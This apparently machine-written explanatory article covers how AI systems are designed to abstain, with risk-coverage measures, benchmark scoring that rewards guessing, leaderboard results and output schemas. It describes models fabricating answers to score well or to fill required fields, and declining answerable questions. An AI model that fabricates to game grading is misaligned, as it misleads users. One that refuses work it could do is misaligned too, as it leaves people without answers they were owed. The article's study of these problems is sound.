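# Abstention as a designed output: how AI systems are built to say "I don't know", and what it costs

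## What abstention is and how it is measured

In artificial intelligence research, abstention means declining to answer a question because the system has too little knowledge or evidence to answer it. These systems are mostly large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that write an answer a piece at a time, together with the software around them. A language model can produce a fluent answer to almost any question, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Designers can give the model an explicit way to return "I don't know", or they can add a check that blocks unsuitable answers before they reach the user. Both approaches reduce the number of confident errors, but they also leave people without some answers that would have been right.

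### What counts as abstention

In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define abstention as the refusal to answer a query. They sort its causes into three groups: the question may be ambiguous or unanswerable, the model may lack the knowledge, or an answer may conflict with human values such as safety and privacy. The last is a separate subject. A model may have all the information it needs to explain how to pick a lock, but decline because its developer has disallowed the request. This is a policy refusal, which better evidence would not change.

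People confuse the two because the replies sound alike. A model asked for someone's phone number should decline if the person is fictional, because there is no number to give, and also if the person is real, to protect their privacy. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built 213 sets of closely matched prompts, each with two that a model should decline and two near-copies that it should answer. They then compared the internal activations of six models. The shift from answering to declining had a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical directions. A simple classifier trained to detect policy refusals from the activations also detected knowledge-based ones with 80 to 86% accuracy, but a classifier trained on knowledge-based refusals detected policy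 refusals with only 58 to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

Son and colleagues kept only prompts on which all six models behaved as intended, so their data contain no borderline cases. Still, the overlap is a practical reason to count the two separately. Training a model to be more careful about harm could plausibly also make it decline questions it could have answered, and counting "I can't help with that" replies would not distinguish the two effects.

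Hedged answers and clarifying questions are harder to classify. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that pools 20 datasets, gives the example of an owner who has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without stating its weight. A model abstains if it replies that nobody can work out the dose without the weight. If it asks what the dog weighs, it postpones the decision and may still answer or abstain once the owner replies. If it suggests 50 mg and adds that the owner should check with a vet, it gives a hedged answer.

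Kirichenko and colleagues count clarification and expressions of uncertainty as abstention, and Wen and colleagues use "partial abstention" for a reply that declines and then guesses anyway. A strict definition, which counts a hedged answer as an answer that can be right or wrong, is cleaner for measurement, because a reply that contains a dose may lead somebody to give that dose even if the reply is hedged. The broad definition yields more abstentions from the same transcripts, which matters when comparing published figures. It also makes the count less certain. Kirichenko and colleagues used a second language model to decide whether each free-text reply was an abstention, and it was correct on 88% of a hand-labelled sample.

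### Three grounds for abstaining

The model may lack the answer because the fact is obscure or dates from after its training. The answer may also be missing from the documents supplied with the question, as when a lawyer asks about the notice period in a contract that doesn't have one. Or the question may have no answer, perhaps because nobody has found one or because it rests on a false premise.

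The six scenarios in AbstentionBench fit this division reasonably well. Its stale questions, about events after a model's training, are gaps in knowledge. Its questions with underspecified context are cases where the document lacks the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of these by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems, so a problem might ask for a total without giving the quantities. The other four scenarios (unknown answers, false premises, subjective questions and unclear intent) are all questions without a single correct answer.

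The boundaries between these categories can blur. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) construct pairs of questions that differ in one detail. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" is clear, but without the year it is ambiguous because more than one film has that title. "Who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*?" has an answer, but the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a made-up novel, does not. Itai and colleagues classify the question about the made-up novel as a limit of the model's knowledge, although there is nothing for anyone to know. This is defensible because a book that nobody wrote and a book missing from the training text look the same inside a model, since neither has left a trace. An outside check, such as searching a library catalogue, can sometimes tell them apart.

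The reason for abstaining mostly affects what should happen next. A search may fill a gap in the model's knowledge, and another document may supply what the first one left out, but searching will not find a right answer to a question with a false premise.

### The basic measures

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 questions, all of which have answers. With no way to abstain, it answers every one, 800 correctly and 200 wrongly. Its designers then add a gate, which checks each answer before the user sees it. The gate withholds 250 answers, 150 wrong and 100 right. The user receives the other 750, of which 700 are right and 50 are wrong. Four measures describe the result.

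- Coverage is the share of questions that get an answer: answers given ÷ questions asked = 750 ÷ 1,000 = 75%.
- Risk is the share of the answers given that are wrong: wrong answers given ÷ answers given = 50 ÷ 750 = 6.7%. Before the gate it was 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20%.
- Rejection precision is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong: wrong answers withheld ÷ answers withheld = 150 ÷ 250 = 60%.
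- Over-abstention is declining questions that the system would have answered correctly. As a rate: right answers withheld ÷ all answers that would have been right = 100 ÷ 800 = 12.5%.

If the system withheld 250 answers at random instead of using the gate, on average 50 of them would be wrong and 200 right, because a fifth of all the answers are wrong.

| | No gate | Gate | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
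| Right answers given | 800 | 700 | 600 |
| Wrong answers given | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| Coverage | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Risk | 20% | 6.7% | 20% |
| Rejection precision | none withheld | 60% | 20% |
| Over-abstention | 0% | 12.5% | 25% |

The lottery leaves the risk unchanged, since an answer that reaches the user is as likely to be wrong as before. Counting only errors would hide this, because their number falls from 200 to 150. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, make this criticism of much of the existing research, which often reports a single score over all questions. Any such score assigns a value to abstaining, usually implicitly. Accuracy over all 1,000 questions treats an abstention as an error, and by that score the gate makes the system worse, lowering accuracy from 80% to 70%. The share of all questions that get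 a wrong answer treats an abstention as a success, and the gate lowers it from 20% to 5%. Subtracting this share from accuracy values an abstention midway between an error and a success, and the gate raises the result from 60% to 65%.

Coverage, risk and rejection precision are tied together by arithmetic. Write r₀ for the risk with no abstention, c for coverage and p for rejection precision. If the gate leaves the answers themselves unchanged, the new risk is

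r = (r₀ − (1 − c) × p) ÷ c

or, in the example, (0.20 − 0.25 × 0.60) ÷ 0.75 = 0.067. The formula takes the original errors, subtracts the ones that the gate caught, and divides by the share of answers that remain. Risk falls only when p is larger than r₀. So a rejection precision of 60%, which sounds mediocre, is three times what chance would give here. Nor could any gate that withheld 250 answers have reached 100%, because there were only 200 errors to catch; the ceiling was 80%. A rejection precision means little without the original error rate and the coverage beside it.

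The over-abstention rate can also mislead. Itai and colleagues, like many others, define it as the share of *answerable* questions on which a model abstains. All 1,000 questions in the example are answerable, so the rate is 25% for both the gate and the lottery, and it does not distinguish a useful check from a useless one. The measure is still useful because test sets often label each question as answerable or not, whereas nobody can observe what a model that declined would otherwise have answered. Wen and colleagues also list "abstention precision", which differs from rejection precision despite the similar name. It is the share of abstentions that fall on questions labelled as ones to decline, so both the gate and the lottery would score zero.

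### The risk-coverage curve

Most gates are adjustable. If every answer has a confidence score, a designer can require a high score and release few answers, or accept a low score and release many. The risk-coverage curve shows the risk at every level of coverage. In the example, the risk is 20% at full coverage and 6.7% at 75% coverage. The lottery's curve is flat at 20%. A perfect ranking puts all 800 right answers above all 200 wrong ones, so its curve stays at zero until coverage reaches 80%, then climbs to 20% at full coverage.

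The area under the curve is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) describes the curve and its area as a standard way to compare models. The area is 0.20 for the lottery and about 0.021 for the perfect ranking. Even the perfect ranking has an area above zero because no ranking can exclude errors at full coverage, when the system answers every question. A weakness of this measure is that it gives equal weight to levels of coverage at which nobody would run the system.

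In practice, the lower the risk already is, the more coverage a system tends to lose when reducing it further. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports results for a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 93.5% accuracy when it had to answer every time. Reducing its risk on test images from 4.9% to 3.8% lowered coverage from 96.0% to 93.2%, a loss of less than three points. Reducing risk from 1.5% to 0.9%, a smaller improvement, lowered coverage by about six points, from 84.7% to 78.6%.

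A designer has to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve, and *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to do it. The designer can set the highest acceptable risk and maximize coverage within that limit, as a clinic would if it tolerated one wrong answer in a hundred. Or the designer can set the lowest acceptable coverage and minimize risk, as a help desk would if its staff could take on only 250 referred questions a day.

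### Origins in pattern recognition

The option to reject comes from machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow treated reading worn or smudged characters as a problem in statistical decision theory and derived the system with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between errors and rejections.

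El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and asked which combinations of risk and coverage a learning system can achieve. A system can always achieve zero risk by rejecting every input. They proved that for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, there are data on which a learner can guarantee zero risk only by rejecting everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv later applied selective classification to deep neural networks, using a method that takes a desired risk and finds the confidence threshold that achieves it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the method guaranteed an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while the network answered almost 60% of the time. The network could name five classes per photograph, and its answer counted as correct if one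 of them fitted.

### Where designers can build abstention in

The character readers could reject only at the end, by comparing a score with a threshold. Abstention can be built into a language model and its surrounding software in more places. Tests and training can score "I don't know" above a wrong answer, whereas most scoring gives both zero. An output schema, which specifies in machine-readable form the fields and values an output may contain, can include an escape value such as "insufficient_evidence". An evidence gate outside the model can block an answer unless its sources pass set tests. A restricted query system can translate questions into a fixed set of lookups and decline any that fall outside it, without estimating confidence. Selective answering lets the model write an answer, then withholds it if a separate confidence score is too low. Abstention training teaches the model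 itself when to decline, though Zhang and colleagues find that the resulting coverage is hard to change afterwards.

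## How scoring decides whether a model guesses

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this grading explains why models still make up answers despite extensive work to stop them. The paper's explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training.

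In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that imitates well will produce some false statements even if the text contains none. They compare generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid, and show that a model's error rate in generating is at least roughly twice its error rate in judging. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear there only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The proof covers models fresh from pretraining and does not make errors inevitable in general. A program that used a table of stored answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" to everything else, would make no errors.

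Later training could teach the model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because of how answers are graded. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability q of being right. Under right-or-wrong grading, giving the answer earns q points on average and declining earns zero, so answering is better whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about one time in 365, scores higher on average than declining. The researchers call the proof trivial. To illustrate the behaviour, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

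If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser gets the higher score. A developer who uses such scores to compare model versions or training methods will tend to keep the guesser.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice exams, and SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real programming problems on which abstaining scores the same as submitting a broken fix. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" could still score below a fabrication. The ten are a selection of prominent tests, and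 "I don't know" is the correct answer in some less prominent ones, including a test of social bias on a safety leaderboard from one of the organisations behind the influential leaderboards.

### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a probability t in each test question as a confidence target, and instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident that it is correct. The instruction includes the scoring rule that justifies this threshold, under which a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0.

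The penalty follows from a short calculation. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −λ. An answer with probability q of being right then earns, on average,

q − λ(1 − q)

This is greater than zero, the score for abstaining, when

q > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

Setting the right-hand side equal to t and solving for λ gives λ = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence target t | Penalty for a wrong answer λ |
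|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it when the target is 0.75, because it gains 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average. At a target of 0.9, the same answer loses 1 point on average, so the model should decline. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but that penalty corresponds to a target of two-thirds.)

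Exams have long penalised wrong answers, including several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers have also used penalties in specialised tests of hallucination, mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the mainstream benchmarks that developers already compete on to include a penalty and state it in the question. If the penalty is unstated, its size largely determines the ranking, because higher penalties favour models that abstain more often. If the question states it, a single model can adjust how often it answers and score best at every penalty. Testers can check whether a model adjusts by asking the same questions with different stated penalties and comparing accuracy and error rates, without asking the model to give its confidence as a percentage.

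The rule depends on the model's confidence matching how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the two matched well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards.

### Objections to the argument

Any particular penalty may seem arbitrary. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which depends on the application and on who is asking, but they think that is impractical for a general test. They argue that a stated target makes the grading fair even if someone picked it at random. This works for checking whether a model follows the target it is given, but less well for a leaderboard, whose designers have to decide how much each target counts when they combine the results into one ranking.

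Kalai and colleagues argue that adding more hallucination tests, though simpler than changing the existing benchmarks, would not be enough to discourage guessing. A single test can stop a model from opening too many replies with "Certainly", because dropping the word doesn't lower its scores elsewhere. But a model that stops guessing loses points on almost every other test, so a few tests that reward caution won't outweigh the rest. They also argue that web search won't solve the problem, because under right-or-wrong grading a guess still has a higher expected score than "I don't know" when the search finds nothing.

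They also concede that the three categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" have limits. Errors differ in size, but their framework counts a biography with one false date as wrong, just like one with ten. Hedged answers and clarifying questions don't fit any of the categories. They still defend the three categories as an improvement on just right and wrong.

The causal claim is the weakest part of the argument. Kalai and colleagues show that the grading rewards guessing, and they infer that it causes much of the guessing that users see. They did not test this by training one model under two scoring schemes and comparing the results. Researchers who use these rewards in training come closer to such a test. Other pressures could also produce the same behaviour. For example, people choosing between two assistants may prefer the one that answers, and changing the leaderboards wouldn't affect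 that preference.

### From points to costs

Somebody running a real system cares about costs more than points. Chow's work on the reject option provides the rule in that form. Let a right answer cost nothing, an error cost k and an abstention cost a. Giving an answer with probability q of being right costs k(1 − q) on average, so answering is cheaper than abstaining when

q > 1 − a/k

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If an error loses ten times as much as an abstention, the system should answer when it is more than 90% sure. Under right-or-wrong grading, an abstention loses as much as an error, so the threshold is zero and the system should always answer. The two versions of the rule agree because, compared with answering correctly, abstaining loses 1 point and answering wrongly loses 1 + λ, so a/k = 1/(1 + λ).

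The same costs show whether a gate is worth having. In the example of 1,000 questions, the system without a gate made 200 errors, at a cost of 200k. The gate withheld 250 answers, 150 of them wrong, and let 50 errors through, at a cost of 50k + 250a. The gate is cheaper when 250a is less than 150k, that is, when

a/k < 0.6

This equals the gate's rejection precision because a withheld answer always costs a but saves k only if the answer was wrong, which happens 60% of the time for this gate. If each error costs $100 and each abstention costs $20, the gate reduces the total cost from $20,000 to $10,000. If each abstention instead costs $70, perhaps because a specialist has to answer the question, the gate raises the total to $22,500.

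Declining all 1,000 questions would carry a total penalty of 1,000a. This is lower than the gate's penalty when a/k is below about 0.067, the error rate among the released answers. The gate is the best of the three options when a/k is between 0.067 and 0.6.

A gate can do more good than harm overall and still withhold too many answers, because the 60% error rate is an average over answers of very different quality. Suppose that 100 of the 250 withheld answers had a 90% chance of being wrong and the other 150 had a 40% chance. If an abstention does half as much harm as an error, withholding all 250 does as much good as preventing 25 errors, while withholding only the worse 100 does as much good as preventing 40. The designer should therefore apply the test to each group of answers separately, where the scores allow it. Estimating a and k for a real clinic or law firm is harder.

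### A leaderboard that penalises errors

The best-known test that now penalizes wrong answers comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Each answer is a short, exact fact, such as the county that contained the farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas case. Models answer from memory, with no documents or search. A second model grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

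The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so λ = 1 and the best policy is to answer when more than 50% sure. A model that answers everything and gets half of it right scores zero, and so does a model that never answers. At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for wrong answers.

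Their prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the model has no exact confidence target. A model that read this as a demand for 90% certainty would withhold answers it was 70% sure of, and lose an average of 0.4 points on each. The grading also allows hedged guesses. In one example given to the grader, a model replies that it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment, then names two philosophers, one of them the right one. The instructions count this as not attempted, so the guess carries no risk.

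The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. It has 3,000 questions and excludes those that most models had come to answer correctly. As of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. But Fable 5.1 ranks first on accuracy alone, with 68% of all questions right.

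The published figures are enough to work out why. Fable 5.1 got 68% of the questions right and scored 46, so it got 22% wrong and answered about 90%. Artificial Analysis reports that Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right. If R is the percentage Carbon got right, its score of 54 equals R − 0.11 × (100 − R), so R = 58.6. Carbon therefore got 4.6% wrong and answered about 63%.

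| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 58.6% |
| Wrong | 22% | 4.6% |
| Coverage | about 90% | about 63% |
| Risk | about 24% | about 7% |
| Score with λ = 0 | 68 | 59 |
| Score with λ = 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 46 | 54 |
| Score with λ = 3 | 2 | 45 |

The two models score the same when 68 − 22λ = 58.6 − 4.6λ, which gives a λ of about 0.54. Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true crossing point could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.60. Fable is the better choice below it and Carbon above it, which means Carbon is better once an error is more than about one and a half times as bad as an abstention. Under the halved penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest, Fable leads by about a point, which is too close to call after rounding.

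These scores also assume that each model would behave the same whatever the penalty. Fable might well decline more often if the question stated a penalty of 3, but the benchmark doesn't currently test this.

The coverage and risk figures assume that neither model gave partly right answers, which would count as answers but as neither right nor wrong. The crossing point doesn't depend on this assumption, provided that such answers score zero. The assumption looks roughly safe for Fable. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable had an attempt rate of 93.4%, an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6% on the older questions, which leaves about 2% for partly right answers. Fable's entry on the board is also labelled "Default Fallback", meaning that a second model may handle some of the questions. For Fable's predecessor, Claude Fable 5, Artificial Analysis (2026)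 put the share handled by a second model at 9%.

### Why the "hallucination rate" is not risk

The 11% reported for Carbon is what Artificial Analysis calls its hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

Unlike risk, this measure excludes right answers from the denominator and includes abstentions. It describes what a model does when it doesn't produce the right answer, so a user deciding how far to trust a reply needs the risk instead. In the example of 1,000 questions, the system without a gate had a risk of 20% but a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstained. Any system that answers every question and never gives a partly right answer has a rate of 100% unless it makes no errors.

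Two models from the 2025 launch show how much the measures can differ. Claude 4.5 Haiku got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5, set to reason at length, got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, about three times Haiku's. Yet when the models gave an answer, they were wrong about equally often. Haiku was wrong on about 22% of all questions and right on 16%, so about 58% of its answers were wrong, compared with about 56% of GPT-5's.

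A model with a low hallucination rate can also have modest knowledge. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) presents Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, based on its leading net score. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, now has the lowest hallucination rate on the board, at 4%. Argon isn't among the top three for net score, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

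The measure matters more now that it counts toward a general ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* says that the Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, and that AA-Omniscience supplies 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. A prominent composite score therefore now gives credit for abstaining, which is a step toward what Kalai and colleagues wanted. The company has also adapted Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine benchmarks that gave no credit for abstaining. It uses the exam's multiple-choice questions, with an added option to decline, in a separate index of how well models make decisions. The main index still scores its own selection of questions from the exam on correctness alone.

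However, the formula can penalize a model for knowing more. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answers to 100 of the roughly 300 questions it declined. It would have 2,140 right answers instead of 2,040, with the same 660 wrong ones. Its net score would rise from 46 to 49 and its risk would fall slightly. But its hallucination rate would rise from 69% to 77%, because the same errors would make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. Its contribution to the Intelligence Index would fall from 8.36 points to 8.30.

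### AbstentionBench and the models since

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer, whereas AbstentionBench focuses on questions a model should decline. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on AbstentionBench and measured how often each one abstained when it should have. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. A carefully written system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question, made models abstain more often but didn't solve the problem.

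The result that attracted the most notice was that training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, where such models are strongest. A plausible explanation, based on Kalai and colleagues' argument, is that reasoning training often rewards only correct final answers, so the model gets no practice at declining problems that have none, such as those with their quantities deleted.

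Those results describe the models of early 2025. Newer reasoning models abstain far more readily in at least one setting, when they don't know the answer to a question. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on AA-Omniscience, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Both models were tested at a high level of reasoning effort.

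## Output schemas with a place for "insufficient evidence"

When a language model's reply goes to another program instead of a person, it usually has to follow a schema, a fixed format that limits what the model can return. Help desk software, for example, may require one of four moods for each caller. If the schema has no option for "I don't know", a model that would have abstained in prose must either make up an answer or violate the schema.

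### How a model fills in a form

An output schema lists the fields in a model's answer and marks which ones are required. It can also limit a field to one type, such as a number, or to a fixed list of values. Most schemas use JSON, a text format that pairs each value with a field name. If a developer only puts the schema in the prompt and asks the model to follow it, the model may still skip a field or add a comment, but constrained decoding prevents both.

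Models write one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around it picks one. With constrained decoding, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the software works out from the schema which tokens are valid at each point and blocks the rest. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write the result as

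p′(x) ∝ p(x) × 1[x is valid]

Here p(x) is the model's own probability for token x, and the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. The software scales the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1.

Constrained decoding guarantees the shape of the output but not its content. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), it raised the share of valid outputs from five small models to 100%, from between 79% and 93%, but did not fix mistakes about what the instructions meant. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that all 21 models tested produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Enforcing the schema on three of them changed the share of correct values by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points.

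### One lease, two schemas

Suppose that a letting agency uses a model to record how much notice each tenant must give. One lease states the address, the start date and the rent, but no notice period. The agency's first schema allows three answers:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "notice_period": {"enum": ["30 days", "60 days", "90 days"]}
  },
  "required": ["notice_period"]
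}
```

Without constrained decoding, the model's answer might have a 90% chance of starting with "not", for "not stated", and chances of 6%, 3% and 1% of starting with "30", "60" or "90". Constrained decoding blocks "not" and multiplies the other three probabilities by ten, so "30" rises to 60%. The most likely output is then `{"notice_period": "30 days"}`. It passes every format check, and nothing in the agency's database distinguishes it from an answer that came from a lease with a 30-day clause.

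*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that blocking invalid tokens cannot make the correct answer less likely, provided the schema permits that answer. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer, given the same prompt and the same prior reasoning. At each step of writing that answer, the unconstrained model gives the valid tokens some total probability. Let Z be the product of these totals. The constrained model then writes the correct answer with probability P ÷ Z, which is at least P because Z is never more than 1. The agency's schema doesn't permit the correct answer, so the probability of that answer falls from 90% to zero.

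The second schema adds an escape value, a status and a reason:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "status": {"enum": ["answered", "insufficient_evidence"]},
    "notice_period": {"enum": ["30 days", "60 days", "90 days", null]}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "status", "notice_period"]
}
```

For the same lease, the model can now return:

```json
{
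  "reason": "The lease gives the address, start date and rent only.",
  "status": "insufficient_evidence",
  "notice_period": null
}
```

The next program uses the status to send the lease to a member of staff, who uses the reason to see what to look for. The schema still allows contradictions, such as a status of "insufficient_evidence" with a period of 30 days, so the agency's own code has to reject them.

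The order of the fields matters because the model writes them in sequence. If the reason comes first, the model describes the lease before it commits to an answer. The prompt template in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) has the opposite order. It asks for a decision to answer or abstain, then the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and finally brief reasoning, which comes too late to affect the decision.

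### PhantomFill

The second schema makes abstention possible, but the model still has to choose it. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested whether models do. The main inputs were 40 invented social-media posts with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves. Each model had to describe how people had reacted. Any specific description was a fabrication because the input didn't include the replies, so a short program could score the JSON outputs without anyone having to judge what was made up.

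Usman kept the post and the question the same and varied the output format. In the first version, the model answered in two to four sentences of prose. In the second, it filled in a JSON schema that allowed an escape value in every field, either "insufficient_evidence" or null. The third version used a JSON schema with no escape values, which required a sentiment from a closed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. Usman ran 40 trials of each version on thirteen models, nine of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them). Opus had 53 trials of each JSON version.

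| Model | Type | Fabricated in prose | With escape values | With required fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | commercial | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | commercial | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | commercial | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | open-weight | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | open-weight | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | open-weight | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | open-weight | 92% | 98% | 100% |
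| Llama 3.1 8B | open-weight | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | commercial | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | open-weight | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3.5 2B (each) | open-weight | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 never fabricated when fields had escape values and did so once in 40 trials when it answered in prose, but it fabricated every time when fields were required. For instance, it would report that opinion was "mixed" and list three themes from replies that did not exist. Eight of the nine open-weight models fabricated at least 92% of the time even when every field had an escape value.

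Those models might have overlooked the option in the prompt, so Usman reran the test on five of them with constrained decoding, which made "insufficient_evidence" or null a valid choice in every field. All five still fabricated answers in every trial. In about 200 trials, they never used an escape value for the sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction, but they used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman infers that the models avoid the escape value wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. Twelve cases from only two models are weak support for that inference. Like counts may also seem to indicate approval but not controversy, which could explain why the fourth field differed.

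As a second set of inputs, Usman gave the four commercial models 20 support tickets that listed details such as priority and previous contacts but had no transcript of the customer's call. When the fields were required, GPT-5.5 made up the customer's sentiment in all 20 trials, usually inferring frustration from the priority and the number of contacts. It made up a list of complaints in 3 trials and a quotation in none. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model could write "no quote available", but it had to choose the sentiment from a fixed list, where it couldn't add a disclaimer.

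Telling models not to infer sentiment did little to help when the schema had required fields. In an earlier version of the task, where models answered in prose, the same instruction had cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. Here it made no difference to GPT-5.5 or to three of the four open-weight models Usman tried. The fourth, Phi-4, went from fabricating every time to never fabricating, but only by filling the form with nulls, which the schema did not permit. Opus, the sixth model, rarely fabricated even without the instruction. This test had only ten trials per model.

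Haiku's 0% in the table also came from breaking the schema. In all 40 trials it wrote a paragraph explaining why it could not fill in the fields. Opus refused in 39 of 53 trials. This is honest, but a program that expects JSON may crash on it. On the tickets, Opus did better by returning valid JSON of its own design, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. A program can at least parse that, though it has to be written to check for that status.

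When Usman supplied the missing transcripts, all four models filled in every required field correctly in all 20 trials, so the earlier refusals were not blanket caution. This control doesn't show whether an escape value would have led the models to leave answerable fields empty.

### How much of this the form explains

Usman concludes that the form itself causes the fabrication. GPT-5.5's results are strong evidence for that, since the 95% confidence interval for its fabrication rate was 0–13% in prose and 91–100% with required fields. The same reversal appeared on the tickets, where it fabricated in none of 20 trials in prose and in all 20 with required fields.

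The other models give much less evidence that required fields increase fabrication. The nine open-weight models already fabricated 91% of the time on average in prose, so the fields could add at most nine points. Sonnet fabricated slightly more in prose than in JSON. The main problem with these models is that they describe reactions they have not seen, whatever the format. Small differences between the prose and JSON columns also mean little, because a second language model judged the prose answers and agreed with another judge only 93% of the time.

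The 100% figures for required fields measure how often a model follows a schema that allows no honest answer. Any reply that follows the third schema must name a sentiment, which counts as a fabrication whatever else the reply contains. Under constrained decoding the model must follow the schema, so whoever wrote the schema has made the fabrication certain. The figures are a useful warning for designers, but they are little evidence of what the model would otherwise have done.

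The study also has only one author, covers two narrow subjects and uses only synthetic English inputs. Usman accessed the commercial models through their makers' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman expects any such instructions to reduce the effect, but instructions to complete a task as specified could equally increase it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new models, which may behave differently.

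### A follow-up with real documents

The closest thing to a replication suggests a different conclusion about open-weight models. In *Padding to k*, a preregistered study, Barali and Paudel (2026) asked eight such models to list every item of a given kind in each of 558 real documents, such as emails, job advertisements and medical case reports. The schema could require at least three or five entries even if the document had fewer.

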